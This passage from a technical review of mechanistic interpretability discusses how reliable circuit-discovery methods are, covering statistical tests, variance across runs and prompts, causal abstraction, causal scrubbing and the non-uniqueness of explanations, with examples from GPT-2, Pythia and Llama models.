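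Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect the approach to reach the largest models. They have begun training sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with linear maps that translate activations between the two. In one trial, they changed the sparse model's signal for quote type and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote.

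## Repeated runs, statistical tests and transfer to other inputs and tasks

Researchers don't know the correct circuits in pretrained language models, but they can still test whether a proposed circuit does better than chance. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual requirements for a circuit into five statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. Two are from compiled Tracr programs. The other four, which researchers had traced by hand, handle indirect object identification, greater-than comparisons, docstring completion and induction.

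### Five tests of six circuits

A statistical test rejects a null hypothesis when the observed result would be very unlikely if the hypothesis were true. In the three strict tests, the null hypothesis describes an ideal circuit, so a circuit passes unless the data provide strong evidence against that hypothesis.

The equivalence test compares the circuit's score with the full model's on each prompt. Its null hypothesis is

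|P(Δ > 0) − 1/2| < 0.1

where Δ is the circuit's score minus the model's. An ideal circuit therefore beats the model on 40 to 60 per cent of prompts. The test counts how often the two differ in each direction, but not by how much. A circuit whose logit difference is always 0.01 too low would fail, while one that is 2 too high on half the prompts and 2 too low on the rest would pass.

In the independence test, experimenters ablate the circuit and keep the rest of the network. If the rest contains nothing relevant to the task, its score on a prompt should be statistically independent of the full model's score on that prompt.

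For the minimality test, Shi and colleagues needed to know how much the score changes when they remove an edge that doesn't matter. They added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges and recorded the change in score. They repeated this 1,000 or 10,000 times to get a reference distribution. An edge of the original circuit counts as unnecessary if the data show that, less than 90 per cent of the time, removing it has a larger effect than removing a random edge.

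| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled: proportion of x's | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Compiled: reversing a list | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Indirect objects | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled circuits show that a circuit can pass these tests. The induction and docstring circuits come from toy transformers, and both circuits from GPT-2 small failed every strict test. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because a test with too little data rarely rejects anything, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real defect.

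The failures also differ in severity. The greater-than circuit could lose about half its edges without becoming less faithful, and the indirect-object circuit about a fifth. Converting hand-traced circuits into lists of edges may have added some of these surplus edges. The docstring circuit passed the minimality test, but it could also lose a few edges without becoming less faithful. Random edges in that small model have almost no effect, so even an edge with a tiny effect looks significant by comparison.

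The two looser tests compare a circuit with 100 random ones. In the sufficiency test, the greater-than and indirect-object circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90 per cent of the model's edges. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because a random circuit of that size will nearly always lack some edge that the task requires.

The necessity test measures the damage from ablating the circuit. Ablating each of the four hand-traced circuits did more damage than ablating random circuits from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could include any edge, this no longer held for the docstring circuit. For the greater-than and indirect-object tasks, corrupting the circuit alone did more damage than corrupting the entire model when activations were replaced with those from corrupted prompts, but not when they were replaced with zeros. Corrupting the entire model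 this way is the same as running it on another prompt, while corrupting only part of it forces the model to combine conflicting signals. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from ablation is not enough to judge a circuit.

### Running the search again

Search algorithms usually return a single circuit with no margin of error. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argue that researchers should treat it as an estimate. The target for an edge e is its average effect over all the prompt pairs that the task allows:

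μ_e = E[S(e, x, x′)]

S is the effect of patching edge e with its value from the corrupted prompt x′ while the model runs on x. A search estimates the average of S from a limited sample and then applies a cut-off, so a small change in an edge's score can determine whether the search keeps that edge.

Suppose a search keeps 100 edges. Eighty are clearly important, and the other 20 come from a group of 60 with almost equal scores. If the search in effect picks these 20 at random, two runs will share about 7 of them. The two circuits will then share about 87 of their 113 distinct edges, which gives a Jaccard index (shared edges divided by distinct edges) of about 0.77.

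Méloux and colleagues studied the indirect-object, greater-than and subject-verb agreement tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They drew 100 new datasets from the original one by sampling with replacement, and repeated the circuit search on each. They also paraphrased prompts, varied the noise used for corruption, replaced averages with medians and compared EAP with variants of EAP-IG. The circuits changed considerably under almost every variation. Varying several settings at once on the greater-than task produced many different circuits, and no method consistently gave similar ones.

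Approximate scores are only part of the cause. Méloux and colleagues also patched every edge exactly on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, and found that an edge's effect varied widely between prompts. Using more prompts gives a more precise estimate of the average effect. If an edge's effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts, the standard error of its average is 0.05 with 100 prompts and 0.005 with 10,000. However many prompts they use, researchers still have to decide whether to use a mean or a median, and which corrupted prompts to choose.

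Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace some of the sampling variation to how EAP-IG weights its gradients. EAP-IG gives every step between the two prompts equal weight, as if the activation always moved the same distance. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the distance that the activation actually moves:

Σ_k g_k (a_{k+1} − a_k)

where a_k is the activation at step k and g_k is the gradient of the metric with respect to it. Suppose an activation takes the values 0, 3, 4, 4 and 4, and the metric rises with it one for one only while it is below 3. The gradients at the start of the four steps are 1, 0, 0 and 0. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient of 1/4 by the total distance of 4 and gets 1. CEAP gets 1 × 3 = 3, which is the true change.

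Wu and colleagues compared CEAP with EAP-IG on samples of 1,000 prompts, using four GPT-2 and Pythia models. The circuits CEAP found from different samples overlapped at least as much as those EAP-IG found, and the two methods' circuits were about equally faithful.

Better weighting does not remove the variation between phrasings. In GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb prompts. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped considerably within each group but hardly at all between them. Circuits also depended on the template in other tasks and in Pythia-160M. Since people can phrase a task in countless ways, Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a comprehensive circuit for it. Results from models with sparse weights gave no strong evidence that sparsity solves this problem.

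They consider a third kind of variation largely harmless, namely how much a circuit's score changes from one prompt to the next. The worst scores tend to occur where the full model's preference hardly changes between the clean and corrupted prompts. This is probably also where Miller and colleagues' extreme scores for the indirect-object circuit occurred.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, try to make the search less dependent on wording. Their method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, ranks components without corrupted prompts. It computes the gradient of the task's loss with respect to the model's weights and averages it over paraphrases of the same prompt. Within each layer's attention or MLP weights, it then finds the few directions that account for 95 per cent of the gradients' total squared size. A component ranks highly if the layer's gradients agree across prompts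 and the component has a large share in those directions.

On twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the method did about as well as the EAP family or better. Its top-ten rankings for indirect objects in GPT-2 small contained only heads from the known circuit. But if different templates use different circuits, averaging over paraphrases blends them. The method also represents each head by its value and output matrices alone, so it ignores the QK part, which would select the attribute if the relation determines where heads attend.

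### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Makou and colleagues varied only how common the words in the prompt were, keeping the task and prompt format fixed. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distractors and the first five words again, and the model should continue with the target. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt came from a single frequency band in The Pile, the training text of the Pythia models. A fifth, control condition drew on all four bands in proportion to how often the words occur. The researchers ran ACDC three times per condition, with fresh words each time, in each of five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

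The models seem at first to use separate mechanisms for rare and common words. In every model, circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, with a Jaccard index 0.013 to 0.032 higher. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were larger. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rarer words reached 92.1 per cent accuracy on more common words, while circuits for common words reached only 71.7 per cent on rarer ones.

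To test this interpretation, Makou and colleagues added the edges that occurred in only one condition to the edges shared by all five. The added edges improved accuracy on other frequency bands 81 to 97 per cent as much as on their own band. If they served only words of one frequency, they should have improved accuracy mainly on their own band. Only about 1 per cent of the added edges recurred in all three runs for their condition.

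Makou and colleagues also swapped the vector at the last position between prompts. In models above 70 million parameters, the answer followed the swapped vector at least 94 per cent of the time, whether or not the two prompts used the same frequency band. They call this combination of different structure and equal function "phantom specialization". Word frequency does affect how early predictions settle. Under the logit lens, they settle after 78 to 90 per cent of the layers for rarer words and after 61 to 72 per cent for common ones.

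The circuits share a nearly sufficient core only if the core is defined loosely. Edges present in all five conditions recovered 14 to 71 per cent of the circuits' accuracy, and the share was lowest in the largest model. Edges present in at least three conditions recovered at least 99 per cent in every model above 70 million parameters. Repeating the experiment with subject-verb agreement gave similar results for transfer and for the shared core, although circuits for rare words were not consistently larger.

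A finding of no functional difference is informative only if the method can detect one, so the researchers ran a positive control. They trained ten small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. One rule was to copy a token from the prompt, and the other was to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules, and in six of these, ablating attention heads impaired copying but left the memorised answers intact, while ablating MLP blocks did the opposite. The same search and tests separated the two rules in all six models. The Jaccard index was 0.79 between circuits from repeated runs on the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

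This shows that the method can detect a division between copying and recall, though it might miss a subtler difference. The circuits also don't distinguish token positions or features within a component. Circuits had a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points on their own band, but it disappeared when the researchers replaced missing activations with zeros. However, using zeros reduced the larger models' circuits to nearly zero accuracy, so any advantage would have been hard to detect.

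### Scoring whole nodes or single edges

ACDC selects edges, but many studies score whole nodes, which lets a head with one outgoing edge in the circuit send its clean output along all its other edges too. Makou and colleagues compared the two approaches on the core shared by all five conditions. Accuracy was 12 to 62 per cent when they kept only the selected edges and 51 to 99 per cent when they kept everything the source nodes of those edges send. The gap grew from 22 percentage points in the smallest model to 85 in the largest, so under node-level scoring a core could look almost complete with most of the necessary edges missing.

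Edge-level scores can also be higher than node-level scores, as they were when Miller and colleagues tested the indirect-object circuit by its logit difference. Researchers therefore need to report which kind they used.

### Other versions of the same task

Averaging over varied prompts can also produce a circuit that combines several mechanisms. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) demonstrated this with addition and entity binding, where the model must report which object is in a given box. In Llama-3.1-8B, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding, while the entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. A search on an equal mixture of prompts returned one circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. These high scores did not show that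 the circuit combined two mechanisms. Of its edges, 28 per cent were in both single-task circuits, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit and 55 per cent only in the entity-binding circuit.

The same could happen within a single task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the number of items or the kind of item, and tested circuits from one variant on another. They counted a test as a failure when the circuit was less faithful on the other variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than sampling noise. The table shows the results for 136 pairs of variants across three models.

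| Task | Works in both directions | Works in one direction | Works in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mainly reflect that task. Success in only one direction may mean that one mechanism contains the other. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for different mechanisms. Some failures were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for reporting the first object scored 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 on prompts that asked about the eighth object.

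Overlap was a poor predictor of transfer. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions and 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one. Rai and colleagues therefore propose grouping prompts by their edge scores before the search and extracting one circuit per group. They treat these groups as hypotheses about which prompts share a mechanism, and test them by comparing how faithful each circuit is on each group's prompts.

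A circuit's average score can hide failures on individual prompts, even when the task variant stays the same. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the ordinary task prompts on which known circuits differ most from the full model. Makou and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that the indirect-object circuit can fail systematically on benign inputs. Wang and colleagues had earlier added an extra mention of "Mary" to prompts to make the model err, but they left the circuit's behaviour on such prompts to future work.

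The worst docstring cases suggest how a circuit can go wrong. In one, the full model correctly continues with the argument "node", but the circuit ranks "file" higher. That name isn't an argument in the prompt; it comes from the second prompt, which supplied the activations outside the circuit. In another case the circuit predicts "image", also an argument from the second prompt. The components outside the circuit evidently carry information that can override it. In the worst greater-than case, though, the circuit and the model both rank "95" first after "1694", so a large difference between their predictions need not mean a wrong answer.

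### Other tasks

A circuit that transfers to every version of its task might also be necessary for unrelated tasks, so Li and Subramani measured consistency and specificity separately. Consistency is how much examples of a task use the same parts of the model, and specificity is how much more those parts matter for that task than for others. The researchers used EAP-IG and relevance patching to extract a circuit from each of 1,000 examples per task, for six tasks in five models. Each example's circuit contained the top 10 per cent of nodes, and the task's circuit contained the nodes that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits.

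The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when the researchers ablate its own circuit, minus the average loss when they ablate the other five tasks' circuits. A gap near zero means that ablating another task's circuit reduces accuracy about as much, on average, as ablating the task's own.

| Nodes and method | Median share of an example's circuit found in the task's circuit (%) | Specificity gap (percentage points) |
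|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6 | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, relevance patching | 78.4 | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9 | 29.4 |
| MLP neurons, relevance patching | 4.5 | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent but hardly specific. Neuron circuits were more specific but less consistent. The neuron circuits for indirect objects were an exception, since ablating them did not change accuracy on that task. In a preliminary test on Gemma-2 2B, features from sparse autoencoders behaved much like neurons.

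The small gaps are less surprising because the circuits contain many MLP blocks. In the two Gemma models, MLP blocks made up 93.5 and 98.5 per cent of the nodes in EAP-IG's circuits. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six tasks shared 17 nodes, 14 of them MLP blocks. Removing whole MLP blocks will damage almost any task, so these results provide little evidence about whether individual attention heads are task-specific.

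Ablating the components found in only one task's circuit usually damaged performance on other tasks as much as on that one. Addition was the exception. Ablating the components unique to its circuit removed 95 per cent of the accuracy on addition, compared with 25 per cent on the other tasks. The circuits also depended heavily on the method used to find them. The circuits EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, while those EAP-IG and relevance patching found for the same task had an index of only 0.23.

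A working mechanism for factual recall might use different neurons from one example to the next. Google DeepMind found that different neurons supplied different facts about Michael Jordan, so the examples in a circuit covering many facts would share few neurons. However, attention heads that extract a type of attribute should recur whenever a prompt asks for that type.

### Noise or equivalent descriptions

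When repeated searches return different circuits, the edges that vary may be noise, or they may contribute something that other edges could contribute equally well. In the second case, the circuits are equivalent descriptions of one mechanism. Experiments by Makou and colleagues favour the second explanation for copying. Adding the edges found in only one condition to the core shared by all five raised accuracy by 12 to 76 percentage points, depending on the model, while adding the same number of random edges raised it by 1 to 3 points.

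Chance still influences which useful edges a search keeps. If two edges are interchangeable, a tiny difference in the data can decide which one ACDC keeps. When Makou and colleagues ranked edges by EAP-IG scores instead, 59 to 84 per cent of the edges found in only one condition fell below the cut-off for a circuit of the same size.

Removing any one of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to 0.44 per cent or less, so the interchangeable edges do not form complete backup circuits. Makou and colleagues say that researchers would have to ablate several of the circuits in a targeted way to show redundancy in the model itself, and not just in the choice of subgraph.

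Neither reading explains every case of instability, because a model can also use different mechanisms for different phrasings. The circuits for the two groups of templates that Wu and colleagues found share almost no edges, but low overlap alone is weak evidence of different mechanisms, as the Pythia circuits show. Rai and colleagues report more convincing evidence, since neither of their two circuits could reproduce the model's behaviour on the other's prompts.

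The same question applies to claims about how recall circuits change during training. Repeating Hakimi and colleagues' circuit extraction on a single checkpoint with different prompts would show how many of the heads specific to single facts change even when the model stays the same.

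## Whether the evidence can single out one explanation

Researchers test what a subgraph computes by writing the proposed computation as an algorithm and checking whether values inside the network behave like the algorithm's variables. They do this to find out, for example, whether a head writes "Apple" or only passes on the identity of Beats Music. Faithfulness scores, repeated searches and transfer tests don't show what a subgraph computes.

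### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, set out the theory behind these tests. It needs a network, an algorithm with named variables, and a mapping between the two. The mapping assigns a separate group of neurons to each variable and translates the activations of that group into values of the variable. Neurons in no group drop out of the explanation. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if the following holds for every intervention i that the mapping covers:

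translate(network under i) = algorithm under translate(i)

In other words, changing the network and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating the change and then running the algorithm.

The usual change is an interchange intervention. The experimenter runs the network on a base input, but replaces the activations of one group of neurons with those from a source input. The experimenter also sets the corresponding variable in the algorithm to the value it has on the source input. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

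In the main example from Geiger and colleagues, the input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm first checks each pair separately and then compares the results. For the base input triangle-triangle, triangle-square, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "false". If the value for the first pair is replaced with the value from a source input whose first pair is square-triangle, neither pair counts as matching, and the answer should become "true". With three shapes there are 81 inputs, 6,561 ways to choose a base and a source, and 531,441 ways to choose a base and two sources. Geiger and colleagues wrote the weights of a small network by hand and checked by program that it agrees with the algorithm on every swap. Researchers can test only a sample of the possible swaps in a language model.

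### Swapping the subject of a factual prompt

Suppose a head extracts the attribute in "The Colosseum is in the country of". The head's output represents a variable in the algorithm, which holds the attribute that fits both the subject and the relation. The experimenter runs this prompt but replaces the head's output with its output on "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of". This changes the variable to France, so the model should answer "France".

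That answer would show that the head carries something that determines the country. But the model would also answer "France" if the head passed on only the landmark's identity and a later MLP block converted it to the country, or if the head wrote the country regardless of what the prompt asked for, as in the additive account. The table compares the three accounts on this swap and three others.

| Base prompt | Prompt that supplies the head's output | Head writes the requested attribute | Head passes on the identity | Head always writes the country |
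|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colosseum, country | Eiffel Tower, country | France | France | France |
| Colosseum, country | Leaning Tower of Pisa, country | Italy | Italy | Italy |
| Colosseum, country | Eiffel Tower, city | Paris | France | France |
| Colosseum, city | Eiffel Tower, country | France | Paris | Rome |

Only the last swap distinguishes all three accounts. The predictions are idealised because they assume that no other component carries information about the landmark in the first two accounts, and that another head supplies the city in the third. In a real model, several heads usually contribute to the answer, so swapping one may shift the logits without changing the answer. Experimenters would then have to swap the heads together or measure the shift.

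### Causal scrubbing

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research describe causal scrubbing, a way to test hypotheses about a network, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. The experimenter replaces activations with ones from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that this should not affect the network's behaviour, then checks whether the behaviour stays the same. The group used the method to refine an account of induction in a small language model and of how another model recognises balanced parentheses.

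If the head in the Colosseum prompt writes only the country, replacing its output with its output from a prompt about another Italian landmark should not change the model's answer, provided that both prompts ask for the same relation. If a second head has nothing to do with the answer, the replacement output can come from any prompt.

A wrong hypothesis can pass this test, as the second row of the table shows. Suppose the hypothesis is that the head writes the country, but the head really passes on the landmark's identity. A later MLP block will turn "Leaning Tower of Pisa" into "Italy" just as it did with "Colosseum", so the answer stays the same and the test misses the error. The test can catch it only if the hypothesis also includes the claim that the MLP block contributes nothing specific to the landmark. The experimenter would then replace the block's output with its output for a landmark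 in another country, which would make the model less likely to answer "Italy".

The choice of prompts can also hide an error. If all the landmarks are in Italy, France and Japan, each country has a different main language, so the hypothesis that the head writes the language permits exactly the same replacements as the hypothesis that it writes the country. Adding landmarks in Germany and Austria, which share a main language, would distinguish the two hypotheses.

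Errors can also cancel. Suppose a hypothesis includes the false claim that two heads are irrelevant, when one adds 1 to the logit of "Italy" and the other subtracts 1. Replacing both outputs leaves the logit about the same. A hypothesis that permits no replacements passes automatically, so passing is stronger evidence when the hypothesis allows the experimenter to replace more of the network.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

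Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual criteria single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive-or. The network is small enough that they could test every subgraph, and 85 subgraphs computed the function perfectly on their own.

For each of the 85 circuits, the researchers then looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate consistent with its inputs. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. One neuron can have two readings. For example, a neuron that adds two binary inputs takes the value 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if everything above 0.5 counts as "true", and AND if only values above 1.5 do.

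Starting from the algorithm did not single out one explanation. At least 56 logical formulas compute exclusive-or within the depth the researchers allowed. They searched the network for only two of these and found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each formula. Swapping internal values therefore could not show which of the two algorithms the network uses, or where it does so.

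In further networks, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians leave out networks in which the search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one mapping.

The raw counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. A working circuit with an irrelevant edge added counts as a second circuit, and exclusive-or has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, that could rule out an explanation. Training one network on several logical functions reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions, and a language model has to do far more. But the problem also occurs in a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, where the small final layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. Méloux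 and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest circuit would solve the problem, because one extra node is a poor reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation.

### Mappings that can fit any algorithm

The mappings in these tiny networks only divide the activations of neurons into ranges. Distributed alignment search is more flexible, since it can rotate a vector before choosing which parts stand for a variable. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the mapping can be any invertible function, however complicated. They prove that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network, under five assumptions:

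1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so that no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, there is some activation that would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions explain why the result holds. If a layer's activations identify the input, the mapping can recover the input and compute the algorithm's variable itself. After a swap, it can produce activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer. The network then only has to preserve information, because the mapping does the computing. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights almost surely meet the second assumption. They think the third usually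 holds in practice, though it may fail in theory.

Their experiments suggest that ordinary training can find such mappings. They used the indirect-object task and an algorithm with one internal variable, the order of the names. With a flexible mapping, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent in Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer mapping had nearly perfect accuracy throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. A linear mapping came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained.

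The choice of mapping also affects where in a network a variable seems to be. In a small network trained on a numerical version of the matching-pairs task, linear mappings were much less successful at locating the comparisons in the third layer than in earlier ones, while non-linear mappings located them almost perfectly in every layer.

The 100 per cent result is less alarming because accuracy was low when the test prompts used names that were not in the mapping's training data. The mapping had evidently learned something about particular names instead of a general variable for their order. The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that a mapping learned from some prompts will work on others. It would therefore be useful to test the non-linear mappings that did well in the BlackboxNLP competition on new subjects.

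### A direction that works through a dormant pathway

Requiring a linear mapping doesn't rule out every false match. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied swaps along a single direction v, which change the activation b of the base prompt to

b + (vᵀa − vᵀb) v

where a is the activation on the source prompt and v has length 1. They give a toy network that turns an input x into the hidden vector (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second number plus the third, which is x. The first number has no effect on the output. The second would have one, but it is always zero. Only the third carries the signal.

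The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 ignores the third number. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the swap changes the hidden vector from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, just as it would if the direction carried the input. The direction's first component picks up the difference between the two inputs, and its second component changes the output through a pathway the network never uses.

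Many such combinations are possible in MLP blocks. In GPT-2 small, a block has 3,072 neurons but writes a vector of only 768 numbers, so its activations can change in at least 2,304 dimensions without affecting its output. Makelov and colleagues searched the block in layer 8, which has no significant role in the hand-traced circuit, for a direction that encodes the order of Mary and John. Swapping along the direction they found reduced the logit difference by 46.7 per cent, while swapping the whole block increased it by 8 per cent. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the block's output, the reduction fell to 13.5 per cent.

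By contrast, swapping along a direction in the residual stream reduced the logit difference by 140.7 per cent, enough to reverse the average preference, and most of the effect remained after a similar correction. So a search for single directions can succeed, but a change in the answer isn't enough to confirm that it has.

The same effect occurs in factual recall. Makelov and colleagues show that a swap along one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one edit like ROME's. An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway in a block that never stored the fact. This would explain why Hase and colleagues found little relation between an edit's success and where causal tracing located the fact.

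In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations, including some that Makelov's group would accept. Wu and colleagues attribute the illusions found in practice to how the group trained and evaluated its directions, though they credit the examples with advancing the field.

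The toy network gives some support to the first objection. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating its hidden coordinates can make the supposedly illusory direction the one that carries the input. In GPT-2, however, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP block with the residual stream. That may not matter to someone who only wants to control the model's answer, but it matters a lot for attribute extraction because the dispute is about which component extracts the attribute.

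### Exhaustive search and formal guarantees

A language model has too many subgraphs to search them all. Even for GPT-2 small, the number of possible subsets of edges has 9,781 digits. More efficient exact methods also face limits. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024, cited by Méloux and colleagues) showed that many exact questions about circuits are computationally intractable. In the worst case, the time needed to answer them grows too fast with network size for any practical computer.

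This rules out a general procedure that is guaranteed to answer those questions exactly for every large network. It provides little evidence about the quality of the circuits that ACDC or EAP-IG find, because trained networks may be much easier to analyze than the worst case. Approximate search may not avoid this difficulty, since some intractable problems are also hard to approximate, so its accuracy has to be measured, for instance on models with planted circuits. More computing power wouldn't make the explanation unique. An exhaustive search was feasible in the exclusive-or network, and it produced tens of thousands of explanations.

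*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. A proof that a circuit matches the model on every input in some range would be much stronger than a good score on a sample of prompts. But if several circuits had such a proof, it would not show which one to choose. All 85 circuits in the exclusive-or network reproduce its behaviour perfectly, so proving this for one would not be evidence against the other 84.

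### Ways to narrow the choice

One response is to restrict the mappings. Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear mappings when researchers have reason to believe that the model encodes the relevant features linearly. Linear mappings tracked the Pythia model's growing ability more closely than flexible ones did, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify treating this as evidence of linear encoding. This kind of restriction removes the trivial matches but leaves others. The misleading direction in GPT-2 was linear, and the many interpretations of the exclusive-or network used even simpler mappings.

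Another approach is to require an explanation to predict the results of new interventions. Once several explanations correctly predict the results of one kind of swap, repeating it does little to distinguish them. It is more useful to test interventions for which the remaining explanations predict different results, such as the last swap in the Colosseum table. Méloux and colleagues also recommend applying causal abstraction more strictly, so that an explanation has to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. That would make it harder to ignore a later MLP block that maps a landmark to its country.

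Researchers can also accept that several explanations are equally good. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Makou and colleagues similarly regard their Pythia circuits as samples from a class of equivalent subgraphs. Accepting several explanations is reasonable if the purpose is to predict or control what a model does.

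For attribute extraction, some differences between equivalent explanations matter more than others. If an attention head writes "Apple" in every explanation, it hardly matters that the explanations include different edges. But if the head writes "Apple" in some and only passes "Beats Music" to an MLP block in others, the tests haven't established whether attention extracts the attribute at all.
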